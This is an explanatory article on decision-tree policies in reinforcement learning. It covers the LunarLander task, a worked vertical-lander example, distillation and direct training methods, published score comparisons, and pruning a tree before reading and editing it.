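# Decision-tree policies in reinforcement learning: reading, testing and editing a learned controller's rules

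## What a tree policy is, and the landing task

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on its surroundings, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the controller picks an action from the current state. Policies today are mostly neural networks, but a policy can also be a decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules that compare sensor readings with fixed numbers and end in an action. Engineers can print the tree, read it from the top, try it on chosen states, and change a number or an action by hand. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, argue that an opaque network is typically not an option when a controller has to pass verification and somebody has to answer for it.

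### The lunar lander

LunarLander, a task that recurs in this literature, is a two-dimensional simulator in which a small craft has to land gently on a pad. It is part of Gymnasium, the open-source library of training environments that Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe in *Gymnasium* (2024). The library runs every task through two commands. "Reset" puts the simulator in a starting state and begins an episode, which is one complete run. "Step" takes an action, moves the simulation forward by one tick, and returns new readings and a reward, the score for that tick. The controller picks its next action from these readings. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the state on which the next one depends.

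The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, lists eight readings in its official documentation, *Lunar Lander*. The pad is at position (0, 0), and the last column gives the factor that converts each raw reading to consistent units.

| Reading | Range | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | −2.5 to 2.5 | 10 |
| Vertical position | −2.5 to 2.5 | 6.666 |
| Horizontal speed | −10 to 10 | 5 |
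| Vertical speed | −10 to 10 | 7.5 |
| Angle (radians) | −2π to 2π | 1 |
| Angular velocity | −10 to 10 | 2.5 |
| Left leg touching the ground | 0 or 1 | – |
| Right leg touching the ground | 0 or 1 | – |

Anyone who reads a tree for this task needs that last column. A threshold of −0.2 on vertical speed looks tiny, but it means 1.5 units per second downward. The ranges can also mislead. The listed range for horizontal position extends to 2.5, but the episode ends once the craft leaves the view at 1, so a rule about positions beyond 1 never applies.

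The controller has four actions: do nothing, fire the left orientation engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right orientation engine. The standard version has no throttle. Each episode starts with the craft at the top centre of the view, where it gets a random push, and ends when its body hits the ground, it drifts out of view, or it comes to rest. The Farama Foundation also caps an episode at 1,000 steps. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, which depends on the state (a crash, say), from truncation, which means only that time ran out, as when a craft hovers for 1,000 steps without landing or crashing.

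The reward has four components, which Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the same task, reports separately:

- a single payment of +100 for a safe landing or −100 for a crash;
- a shaping reward, which rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slower and more upright, with 10 points for each leg on the ground (the craft loses them again if the leg lifts off);
- a charge of 0.3 points for every frame in which the main engine fires;
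- a charge of 0.03 points for every frame in which a side engine fires.

The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many training methods instead use a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a landing bonus of 100 points that is 300 steps ahead is worth about 5 points now.

LunarLander scores are undiscounted, and the Farama Foundation counts an episode as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. *Evolutionary learning of interpretable decision trees* (Custode and Iacca, 2020) gives the reward for moving from the start to the pad and stopping there as 100 to 140 points. With the landing bonus and both legs down, a clean landing therefore earns about 220 points or more before fuel penalties, and firing the main engine for 200 frames would subtract 60 points. In practice, a score of 200 means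 a safe landing without much wasted fuel.

Custode and Iacca apply the mark differently, calling the task solved when the average score over 100 episodes reaches 200. A controller that scored 250 in 95 episodes but crashed and scored −100 in the other five would still meet this standard, with an average of about 232.

### A lander small enough for paper

Eight readings are too many to work through by hand, so the four-leaf example that follows is invented. Its tree was not trained, and its physics is far simpler than a real craft's.

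The craft moves only up and down. Its state consists of two readings, the height h in metres and the downward speed v in metres per second. Gravity adds 2 m/s to v each second. The engine, when it fires, more than cancels gravity and gives a net braking of 3 m/s each second. The controller reads the state every 0.1 s and holds its action until the next reading. Every descent starts at 30 m with v somewhere from 0 to 4, and a touchdown at 2 m/s or less is safe. The whole policy is this:

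```
if h > 12:
    if v <= 6:  coast
    else:       fire
else:
    if v <= 1:  coast
    else:       fire
```

A craft at 20 m, falling at 5 m/s, passes the first test because h is above 12, so the upper branch applies. It also passes the second test because v is at most 6, so the action is to coast. A craft falling at the same speed at 8 m fails the first test, so the lower branch applies. The engine fires because v is greater than 1.

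One step of coasting changes (h, v) to (h − 0.1v − 0.01, v + 0.2), and one step of firing changes it to (h − 0.1v + 0.015, v − 0.3). After one step, a tenth of a second, the first craft is at 19.49 m and falling at 5.2 m/s, and the second is at 7.515 m and falling at 4.7 m/s.

Repeating the calculation gives a complete descent. From 30 m at rest, the craft coasts for 3.1 s, until it reaches 6.2 m/s at a height of 20.39 m. Short bursts of the engine then hold its speed between 5.8 and 6.2 m/s down to 12 m. There the lower branch applies, and steady firing slows the craft to about 1 m/s by a height of roughly 6 m. It descends the rest of the way at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s and lands safely. This run covers only one start, and the permitted start speeds form a continuous range.

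### Nodes, thresholds and boxes

The small tree's three tests are called inner nodes, and the top one is the root. The numbers 12, 6 and 1 are the thresholds. The four places where a path ends in an action are the leaves. A tree in which every test has two outcomes always has one more leaf than inner nodes.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal version. Each inner node has a chosen reading j and a threshold φ, and for a state s it computes

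μ(s) = 1 if s_j > φ, and 0 otherwise.

The output of the node is then

T(s) = μ(s) · T_true(s) + (1 − μ(s)) · T_false(s),

where T_true and T_false are the subtrees below it. Since μ is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms always vanishes, and the calculation runs down a single path until it reaches a leaf.

Every test in the example uses only one reading, which makes the tree axis-aligned. Each test on a path sets an upper or lower limit on one reading, so the whole path confines each reading to an interval, open-ended where the path sets no limit. If a path tests the same reading twice, the second test can only narrow the interval. The states that lead to a leaf therefore form a box, which is a rectangle for two readings, an ordinary box for three, and an eight-dimensional box for LunarLander. In the four-leaf example, the states that lead to the first leaf are exactly those with h above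 12 and v at most 6.

The boxes fill the state space without overlapping, because every state either passes or fails each test it meets. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) write the policy as a sum over leaves, multiplying each leaf's action by 1 if the state belongs to that leaf and by 0 if not. The sum therefore equals the action of the state's own leaf. The action is constant throughout a leaf region, the set of states that end in one leaf, but can change abruptly at the region's boundary. For example, at 5 m/s the craft coasts at 12.01 m and fires at 11.99 m.

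A box usually contains many states that the craft never visits. For instance, the second leaf covers a fall of 50 m/s at a height of 20 m, which no permitted start can lead to. Engineers call a state reachable if the closed loop can enter it from a permitted start, and much of the work of testing and proving is finding which parts of each box are reachable.

### Why engineers want such a policy

The first attraction is that a person can work out the controller's action by hand. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) introduced the usual term for this, simulatability, which means that a human given the input and the parameters could step through every calculation behind the output in reasonable time. In the four-leaf example, this takes two comparisons. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) adds that a tree of limited size is also decomposable, meaning that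 each node makes sense as a rule on its own. The size limit matters because Lipton also warns that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

The second attraction is that an engineer can find the rule behind an action and change it. If the small craft starts its final braking too early, the number responsible is the 12 at the root. Lowering it to 10 changes the action only at heights above 10 m and up to 12 m, with speeds above 1 m/s and up to 6 m/s. The engineer knows exactly where the new policy differs from the old one, but not whether the craft will still land well, because every changed action alters the states that follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) makes such changes practical by turning each inner node into an if-else statement, so that the policy becomes a short Python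 program that experts can edit like any other.

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard policy network with two layers of 64 units. For LunarLander, which has eight readings and four actions, a network of this size would have about 5,000 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them involved in every decision. No single number corresponds to a rule, so an engineer cannot trace a bad action to one number, and changing a number would also affect the output in other states.

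### Oblique and soft trees

Many trees in the literature depart from the simple pattern, and each departure gives up some of these advantages.

An oblique tree tests a combination of several readings. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026), a node multiplies each reading by its own weight, adds the products and a constant, and checks whether the sum is above zero. For the small lander, a natural oblique test would be whether v is greater than half of h, that is, whether the craft is falling fast for its height. The boundary of this test is a sloping line, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a staircase of boxes, and each additional step needs another leaf.

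Custode and Iacca found no set-up that gave satisfying results on LunarLander with axis-aligned trees, while their best oblique tree averaged 272 points with only four inner nodes and five leaves. But each of its tests weighs all eight readings, so the four nodes contain 32 coefficients, and the leaf regions have slanted walls that are hard to picture. As a compromise, Kohler and colleagues allow tests on single readings and on the difference between two readings, such as a player's position minus its previous position, which a person can still put into words. On Atari games, no axis-aligned tree came close to the network it was copying. On MountainCar, however, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, Custode and Iacca's best axis-aligned tree scored −101.7, which was better than their best oblique tree's −106.0.

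A soft tree changes the way a state moves through the nodes. A hard tree follows exactly one branch at each node. In a soft tree, both branches count, with weights that depend on how far the state lies from the boundary. Silva and colleagues replace the 1-or-0 test with the smooth function

μ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·s − φ))),

where β holds the weights of the readings and α sets how sharp the transition is. Soften only the root of the four-leaf example, with α = 1, and consider a craft at 13 m falling at 5 m/s. The upper branch (coast) gets a weight of 0.73 and the lower branch (fire) gets 0.27, so the policy coasts with a probability of 73%. With α = 10 the upper branch would get more than 99.9%, and the tree would be hard for most purposes.

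Softening makes training possible, since gradient methods need an output that changes smoothly with the thresholds. It also makes the tree harder to read, because no state belongs to a single leaf and so there is no single rule to find. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) points out that the standard soft node also weighs several readings at once, which makes it oblique as well as soft.

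Researchers therefore often harden a soft tree after training. For each node, Silva and colleagues keep only the reading with the largest weight and rescale the threshold to match. They also leave one action in each leaf. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) describes choosing the reading in the same way for a heating controller. The hardened tree has the same form as the four-leaf example and is just as easy to read, but it can behave quite differently from the trained soft tree. On LunarLander, Silva and colleagues' best soft tree averaged 97.9 points, while the hard tree they extracted from it averaged −88.

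## Getting a tree that can be read and edited

The tree that Silva and colleagues trained scored 186 points higher than the version a person could read. Anyone who wants to inspect and edit a controller later has to make several decisions about trade-offs like this before training, and most are hard to reverse.

### Choices before training

A tree's rules test the readings it receives, so the rules make sense only if those readings do. Kohler and colleagues trained their Atari trees on the coordinates of the objects on the screen instead of on pixels. Panda and colleagues advise against using trees for images at all, because complex shapes take so many leaves that the benefits disappear. LunarLander's eight readings all have a physical meaning, but the controller may not need all of them. Marton and colleagues show a 59-node tree for CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. Many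 of the tree's lower nodes test the cart's position, although a controller can solve the task perfectly without that reading.

Oblique tests give a reader more numbers to read than axis-aligned tests do. A tree with 32 leaves has 31 tests. If they are axis-aligned, each compares one named reading with a threshold, so the tree contains 31 numbers. If each test instead weighs all eight LunarLander readings, it has eight weights and a constant, so the tree contains 279 numbers.

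When the action is a continuous value, such as a throttle setting, engineers also have to decide whether each leaf holds a fixed number or a linear formula. A fixed number is easy to read, but a formula usually performs better. Panda and colleagues tested one training method with both on the continuous version of LunarLander. The trees averaged 132 points with fixed numbers and 268 with formulas.

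Some methods train an ensemble, a set of trees whose outputs are combined. Marton and colleagues leave ensembles out of their comparison because nobody can interpret a policy made of hundreds of trees. Ensembles are also awkward to edit, because changing a leaf in one tree may have no effect if the other trees outweigh it.

The size limit matters because trees tend to grow as large as they are allowed to. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves and found that even CartPole trees grew far larger than the task required, while MountainCar trees stopped at 340 leaves. Vos and Verwer capped their trees at 16 leaves. A cap on depth can still allow a large tree, since a tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves. A tree capped at 16 leaves stays small but can be up to 15 levels deep on one side if the difficult decisions all lie there.

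### Distillation

The usual way to get a tree is to train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its actions. The simplest version records what the network does in its own episodes and fits a tree to the record once. In 2020 Silva and colleagues tried this on LunarLander and got a tree that averaged −281 points. One likely reason for the low score is that the record covers only states the network visits. After the tree makes a mistake, the craft enters a state that may not be in the record, which makes another mistake more likely.

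An earlier imitation method called DAgger deals with this by running the student and labelling the states it enters with the teacher's actions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built their algorithm VIPER on it. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher for a number of episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a training set from all the records so far, picking states more often if a wrong action there costs a lot.
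3. Fit a tree to this set.
4. Run the new tree in the simulator, and record each state it enters with the action the teacher would have taken there.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, and keep the tree that performed best.

Step 3 uses CART, the standard tree-fitting algorithm. CART finds the single test that best separates the recorded actions, splits the data there, and repeats the process on each part. It never revises an earlier test. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, points out that choosing the best split at each step often produces a poor tree.

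The weights in step 2 come from the teacher's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return the teacher would collect from state s if it took action a once and then carried on as usual. V(s) is the same quantity for the action the teacher would really take. The weight of a state is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

the loss from taking the worst possible action there.

Suppose the small vertical lander earns 100 points for a safe touchdown and loses 100 for a crash and 0.3 for each step of firing. At 25 m and 3 m/s, a tenth of a second of the wrong action lowers the score by a fraction of a point, because the lander has plenty of height left to correct it. At 0.5 m and 2.6 m/s, steady firing brings the lander down at 1.94 m/s, just under the safe limit of 2 m/s. If the engine coasts for one step first, the lander hits the ground at 2.54 m/s and crashes. This state has a weight of about 200, so VIPER draws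 it hundreds of times as often as the state at 25 m.

Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task to show why simply counting disagreements with the teacher is misleading. One policy departs from the teacher on about one step per episode and earns nothing, while another departs on a fixed share of steps, however long the episode, and still comes within one point of the teacher's return. They proved that a weighted version of DAgger keeps the student's shortfall small if the student is accurate in the critical states. The proof doesn't extend to VIPER, because it relies on convexity, a mathematical property that fitting a tree lacks.

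Later experiments cast doubt on VIPER's weighting by Q-values, but not on the DAgger loop. Bastani and colleagues had reported that VIPER's trees were ten times smaller than DAgger's, but in 2024 Kohler and colleagues found no difference between the two methods on Atari Pong for a given number of nodes. On LunarLander, Marton and colleagues got scores of −197 from DAgger and −200 from VIPER with trees of depth 5, and −150 and −169 with depth 8. Kohler and colleagues suggest that poor Q-value estimates may be the cause. Many teachers have no Q-values, in which case VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability with which the teacher picks each action. An engineer who wants a small tree can probably use a teacher without good Q-values and lose little.

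INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, keeps the loop but changes the readings the tree can test. It first removes idle readings, which stay constant, such as the positions of the ladders in the game Kangaroo. It then adds the difference between every pair of remaining readings as a quantity that a node can test. The game Seaquest has 172 readings, which would make 14,706 pairs, but only 54 of them ever change, which leaves 1,431 pairs. Without first removing the idle readings, the method ran out of memory on the larger games.

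CART then fits a tree with a set maximum number of leaves. In the standard set-up, INTERPRETER fits ten trees in turn, adding 10,000 simulator steps each time, and keeps the best. It converts that tree into a Python program and merges redundant branches. The process takes minutes. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, but they failed on two simulated walking robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

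Both additions need some thought on a new task. Atari coordinates share one unit, so subtracting one from another gives a distance. LunarLander's eight readings make 28 pairs, and most of these combine unlike quantities, such as an angle and a speed. Even horizontal and vertical position must be converted to common units before their difference means anything. Idle readings, which never changed in training, may well change once the controller is in use, and a tree that has no test for them will not react.

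### Training a tree directly

Distillation has a limit that a better teacher can't remove. Xiong and colleagues note that a student with few leaves may use them to copy decisions that hardly affect the return. The best small tree for a task may behave quite differently from the best network, in which case imitating the network moves the student away from that tree.

The oldest gradient-based alternative is the soft tree, also called a differentiable tree. Silva and colleagues trained theirs with PPO, a standard algorithm that runs the policy, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely in small steps. They preferred it to Q-learning after studying a four-state problem in which the best threshold was 2.5. Q-learning's updates to the threshold could stop at five values, four of them wrong, while those of the PPO family could stop only at 2.465.

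Converting a soft tree into a hard one can change what the policy does. Suppose a soft node for the small lander is more likely to fire than coast when v − 0.5h is above zero. For a craft at 20 m falling at 5 m/s, this gives 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the node coasts with a probability of over 99%. Hardening keeps only the reading with the largest weight, which is v, so the test becomes "v greater than 0". The craft now fires whenever it is falling, and if it starts at rest, it hovers near 30 m until time runs out.

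*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) attributes the mismatch to choosing a single reading or action and to replacing a gradual transition with an abrupt one. How much the mismatch matters depends on the task. In 2020, Silva and colleagues' CartPole tree dropped from 500 points to 499.5, while their LunarLander tree went from landing some of the time to crashing.

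SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, avoids the conversion by keeping the tree hard throughout training. Each node computes the smooth function and rounds the result to 0 or 1. With a root threshold of 12 m, the function gives 0.73 at 13 m, which rounds to 1, so the craft coasts outright. Rounding normally blocks gradient training, because a tiny change in the threshold doesn't change the rounded result. SYMPOL therefore uses a straight-through operator, which ignores the rounding when calculating the update and uses the slope of the smooth function (about 0.2 here). A neural network estimates how good each state is during training, but it isn't part of the final controller.

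The drawback is instability, since a change to a test near the root can send a large share of states down other paths. To counter this, Marton and colleagues collect more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. SYMPOL avoided a loss on conversion, so its LunarLander tree matched the trained policy, but that policy averaged only −57 and mostly failed to land.

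Panda and colleagues object that the straight-through operator improves one function while the controller runs another, and that the resulting errors accumulate over a long training run. Their method, DTSemNet, writes a hard oblique tree as a neural network that gives exactly the same output. Each weight in the tree corresponds to one adjustable weight in the network, and the network's other weights are fixed. When the controller chooses from a list of actions, ordinary gradient training therefore needs no approximation. The trained tree is hard, but every test in it uses a weighted sum of the inputs.

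DTPO (2024), by Vos and Verwer, trains a tree without differentiating it. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and calculates how the action probabilities should shift in each visited state to raise the return. It then fits a new regression tree (a tree that predicts numbers) to the shifted probabilities, and keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective. Every ten rounds, DTPO tests a copy in which each leaf always takes its most probable action, and the best such copy becomes the final policy. Rounding the leaves this way is a mild form of hardening, but DTPO scores the rounded trees before choosing one.

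With 16 leaves, DTPO averaged 494 on CartPole, compared with 367 for VIPER. On a version of Pendulum with two actions, DTPO did far worse than VIPER, scoring −628 against −207. Neither method did better on both tasks. Training for 1,500 rounds of 10,000 steps takes 15 million simulator steps.

Custode and Iacca used evolution to find the tests and Q-learning to choose the action at each leaf. Their algorithm mutates a population of trees, trains each tree's leaves in the simulator, and replaces a parent only if the new tree scores higher. The designer doesn't have to fix the shape of the tree beforehand, whereas the gradient methods usually require this.

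### Searching for the best small tree

Two methods from 2025 offer guarantees of a kind that training can't give, at the price of stronger requirements.

SPOT, by Xiong and colleagues, needs a complete model of the task: a finite list of states and, for every state and action, the probability and reward of each possible next state. It starts with a tree and calculates the value of every state under it. It then searches for the tree whose actions improve most on those values, weighting each state by how often the current tree visits it. This search is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables, such as which reading a node tests, must be whole numbers. The solver divides the possible trees into groups and discards any group whose best possible result is worse than that of a tree already found. SPOT makes these divisions using only the variables that describe the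 tree, so it can handle larger tasks than an older method by Vos and Verwer, which also divided on variables for every state and worked with 1,000 to 10,000 states.

LunarLander remains a poor fit. Dividing each of its six continuous readings into ten intervals, and including the four combinations of leg contact, already gives four million states. Somebody would have to supply the transition probabilities for all of them. The guarantee would also apply to the grid and not to the simulator.

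*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) describes an algorithm that requires only a simulator, not a model of the environment. The simulator must always respond in the same way to the same action in the same state. The user supplies the start states, a list of permitted thresholds and a maximum tree size. The algorithm searches all the trees that fit these limits and returns the best, for instance the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps.

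The algorithm saves time by using each run to identify thresholds it doesn't need to test. At 6 m/s the small lander falls 0.6 m between readings. If the simulator records it at 12.3 m and then at 11.7 m, root thresholds of 11.8 and 12.2 lead to the same descent, so the algorithm tests only one of them.

The savings are large, but there are still many possible trees. With height thresholds every metre from 1 to 29 and speed thresholds every 0.5 m/s up to 8, there are 45 possible tests. A tree shaped like the four-leaf example has three tests and four leaves, each with two possible actions, so there are 45³ × 2⁴, or about 1.5 million, such trees. For a LunarLander tree with 16 leaves and only ten thresholds per continuous reading, the count exceeds 10³⁶. The method therefore suits controllers with a handful of nodes. Its guarantee covers only the listed starts, and any list leaves gaps because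 the small lander's start speeds form a continuous range.

| Method | Teacher | Simulator | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | yes, with Q-values or action probabilities | yes | no |
| INTERPRETER | yes, Q-values optional | yes | no |
| Soft trees, SYMPOL, DTSemNet | no | yes | no |
| DTPO | no | yes | no |
| Evolution with Q-learning | no | yes | no |
| SPOT | no | no | yes, with a finite list of states |
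| Search by Demirović and colleagues | no | yes, deterministic | no |

### Scores on LunarLander

The scores below are all for the standard four-action version, which counts as solved at 200 points. The ± figures are the spreads as published.

| Study | Tree | Size | Average return | Network in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | soft tree, hardened | up to 32 leaves | −88 ± 20 | 88 ± 21 |
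| Custode and Iacca | evolved, oblique | 5 leaves | 272 | – |
| Marton and colleagues | SYMPOL | 55 nodes | −57 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | distilled with DAgger | 270 nodes | −150 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | VIPER | depth 5 | −200 | 241 |
| Marton and colleagues | soft tree, hardened | 20 nodes | −221 | 241 |
| Panda and colleagues | DTSemNet, oblique | up to 32 leaves | 252.5 ± 3.9 | 245 ± 14.5 |
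| Panda and colleagues | VIPER | depth 5 | 86.7 ± 7.9 | 245 ± 14.5 |
| Ringer and Tokic | distilled | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable. Marton and colleagues average scores over 25 episodes, five from each of five training runs. Panda and colleagues test five policies on 100 episodes each and report the spread between policies, not between landings. Custode and Iacca's 272 is the score of their best tree. The early papers also used older releases of the simulator.

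Such details can matter a lot. The scores in the two VIPER rows are 287 points apart, although the algorithm and depth limit are the same and the studies' networks are about equally good. Panda and colleagues also report that VIPER needs more than 1,300 leaves to perform nearly as well as their own 32-leaf tree. An engineer can't predict a tree's score from the method's name and has to measure it.

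Small axis-aligned trees would be the easiest to edit, but none of those in the table scores above 87 points. The trees that reach 200 points either use oblique tests or may have up to 1,024 leaves.

Ringer and Tokic's result is also odd because the tree scored 84 points more on average than the teacher it copied. The ranges within one spread of the average overlap only slightly, at 175 to 291 for the tree and 115 to 183 for the teacher. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the teacher was overfitted, meaning too closely adapted to its training runs, and that the simpler tree generalised better, but they did not test this.

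The teacher's score is the more surprising of the two, because the networks in the 2024 and 2026 comparisons reached 241 and 245. A mismatch between simulator versions might explain it. For the continuous lander, Ringer and Tokic list a teacher from version 2 of the task, but they list its tree's score again under version 3. If they also tested the four-action teacher in a newer version, it may have been at a disadvantage. On most of their other tasks, the tree did about as well as its teacher or worse. On Walker2d, it scored 1,815 against the teacher's 3,917.

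### What the tree's origin means for an editor

A distilled tree copies the teacher's faults and adds its own. When a rule looks wrong, the quickest check is to feed the same state to the teacher. If the teacher takes the same action, the fault came from the teacher, and refitting the tree from that teacher will undo any hand edit. If the teacher acts differently, the tree probably had too few examples or too few leaves in that region, and more data may be a better remedy than an edit. The teacher and the recorded states are worth keeping for this check. A departure from the teacher can also be an improvement, as with Ringer and Tokic's lander.

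Hardening a soft tree changes the policy, so the soft tree's training curve and test scores don't describe the hard tree. An editor has to test the hard tree before editing it. Otherwise, the editor can't tell whether a poor landing afterwards was caused by the edit or the hardening. If a rule makes no sense, it can help to check the original soft node, which may have relied on a second input that the hardening removed.

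With SYMPOL, DTSemNet and the search methods, the printed tree is the policy that was optimised, so there is no earlier version to consult. DTPO is a partial exception because its leaves hold probabilities until the last step. Engineers who save those probabilities can see roughly which leaves are safer to edit. Changing a leaf that was split 51 to 49 between two actions is much safer than changing one that gave nearly all the probability to a single action. An optimal tree from SPOT or from an exhaustive search loses its guarantee of optimality with the first edit, but engineers can still measure how much performance the edit loses by comparing the new tree with the best one the search found.

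## Simplifying the tree and reading its rules

Training and distillation usually leave more branches than the policy needs, so it makes sense to prune a tree before reading it. Cuts that leave every action unchanged need no testing. If a cut changes any action, the only way to find out whether the change matters is to run the pruned tree.

### Cuts that change no action

The simplest way to shrink the tree is to merge sibling leaves that have the same action. If both outcomes of a test lead to "fire", a single leaf can replace the test. Merging can leave the node above with two identical branches, so the procedure works upwards until no such pair is left. Ringer and Tokic attribute these pairs to distillation, which does not penalise unnecessary splits. CART will divide a node where the teacher fires 95% of the time into one part with 99% and another with 80%, because the split improves the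 fit, even though the tree then fires in both. Merging is harmless only when each leaf holds one fixed action. If the controller draws its actions at random from stored probabilities, merging the 99% and 80% leaves changes how often it fires in each part.

A second kind of cut removes branches that no state can enter. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, call their version contextual pruning. The algorithm starts at the root with the lowest and highest possible values of each reading and narrows these limits after every test as it moves down the tree. If a node's threshold lies outside the limits at that node, the test can have only one outcome, so the algorithm deletes the test and the unreachable branch. It visits each node once, so even large trees take little time.

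A CartPole tree that Silva sent privately to Custode and Iacca shows how much this can save. Here θ is the angle of the pole in radians and ω its angular velocity:

```
if ω > 0.18:
    if ω > -0.30:
        if θ > -0.41:  push right
        else:          push left
    else:
        if θ > 0:      push left
        else:          push right
else:
    if θ > 0:
        if ω > -0.30:  push right
        else:          push left
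    else:              push left
```

An ω above 0.18 is also above −0.30, so the second test always succeeds and its "else" branch never runs. CartPole ends the episode when the pole leans by more than about 0.21 radians, so the test against −0.41 always succeeds too. Three of the six tests remain. The cart pushes right if ω is above 0.18, or if θ is above 0 and ω is above −0.30, and otherwise it pushes left. Custode and Iacca's own simplification halved this tree's complexity score, and the tree still scored the full 500 points.

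Paleja and colleagues achieved far larger reductions in tree size in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an AI partner cook soup together. They trained trees with 256 leaves, because large trees learned more easily than small ones, then pruned them to two leaves in one kitchen and three in another without changing their behaviour. But all 13 readings in their game were yes-or-no values. One test determines such a value, so any later test of it on the same path is redundant. A second test of a continuous reading usually narrows the interval further and has to stay, so a LunarLander tree is unlikely to shrink nearly as much.

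The result also depends on the ranges. If a faulty sensor sends a value outside its listed range, the original tree might take a branch that the pruned tree no longer has.

Custode and Iacca's own simplification looks similar but gives a weaker guarantee. They run the finished tree for 100 episodes, delete every node that was never visited, and then merge identical leaves. A branch used on average in one episode out of 100 has a 37% chance of never being visited in such a test, and deleting it would remove a rule for a rare situation.

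### Cuts that change behaviour

Ringer and Tokic's pruning method also uses visit counts, but it checks every cut by running the policy again. It assumes that a node the policy seldom visits probably matters little, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the policy and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes. The first batch is the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, which gives 32 nodes for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
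3. Run the shortened policy and measure its average return.
4. If the return is at or above a floor, keep the cut, merge identical leaves and count the visits again. If not, split the batch in half and try each half separately, down to single nodes if necessary.
5. Set aside the nodes that failed, retry them once the other candidates run out, and stop when nothing more can go.

Each accepted cut goes on record with its measured return, so a reviewer can later see what every simplification cost. The floor for the next cut is

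R_min = min(max(R_last − Δ, Φ), Γ),

where R_last is the return of the current tree. Suppose the original tree scored 236.5, and the engineer allows a loss of 5% of that per cut and 20% in total. Then Δ, the permitted loss per cut, is 11.8 points, and Φ, the lowest acceptable return, is 189.2. Γ is the original return minus Δ, or 224.7. It caps the floor, so that one lucky score doesn't make every later cut look like a failure.

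The pseudocode in the same paper uses min(Φ, R_last − Δ), the lower of the two limits, whereas the formula uses the higher. If the current tree scores 195, the next one must score at least 189.2 under the formula but only 183.2 under the pseudocode. Since each accepted loss lowers the next limit, the pseudocode sets no absolute minimum. Anyone who implements the method should probably follow the formula.

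The four-leaf example shows why visit counts need a floor. The descent from rest takes 124 steps, and the leaf that fires above 12 m at more than 6 m/s handles only six of them, fewer than any other leaf. If a pruning tool merged this leaf into its coasting sibling, the craft would coast down to 12 m and reach 8.6 m/s. Firing steadily from there would slow it only to 2.2 m/s at touchdown, above the safe limit of 2 m/s.

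Ringer and Tokic compared this method with two simpler ones. One cuts every branch at a fixed depth. The other replaces a node with a leaf when nearly all its samples have the same action, as measured by the impurity 1 − Σp², where p is each action's share of the samples. In the small lander's upper branch, the lander coasts in 39 steps and fires in six, so the impurity is 0.23. A cut-off of 0.25 would replace the whole branch with "coast" and cause the same crash. The method with the return floor did best on most of their tasks, and on CartPole it reduced the tree to six leaves without losing performance.

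On LunarLanderContinuous, the version with throttle control, the results are harder to judge. These are some of the published steps:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 121 | 136.8 | 157.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The return falls by about 100 points and then recovers to 206.4 with only 32 leaves. Later cuts may have removed harmful branches, as Ringer and Tokic suggest for other tasks where pruning raised the return. The recovery could also be partly luck. How likely that is depends on the number of test episodes, which they don't state.

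If the spreads describe single episodes, as their size suggests, the standard error of an average is its spread divided by the square root of the number of episodes. The trees with 126 and 32 leaves differ by 43 points. With 10 episodes each, the standard error of that difference would be 55 points, and the recovery could easily be chance. With 100 episodes each, it would be about 18 points, and the recovery would probably be real. Neighbouring trees offer some support for a real recovery, since the five published trees with 29 to 33 leaves average 187 points and the five with 116 to 126 leaves average 148. The evidence that 32 leaves is the best size is much weaker. If an engineer picks that tree because it scored highest, its score is probably partly luck, so the engineer should test it again on new episodes.

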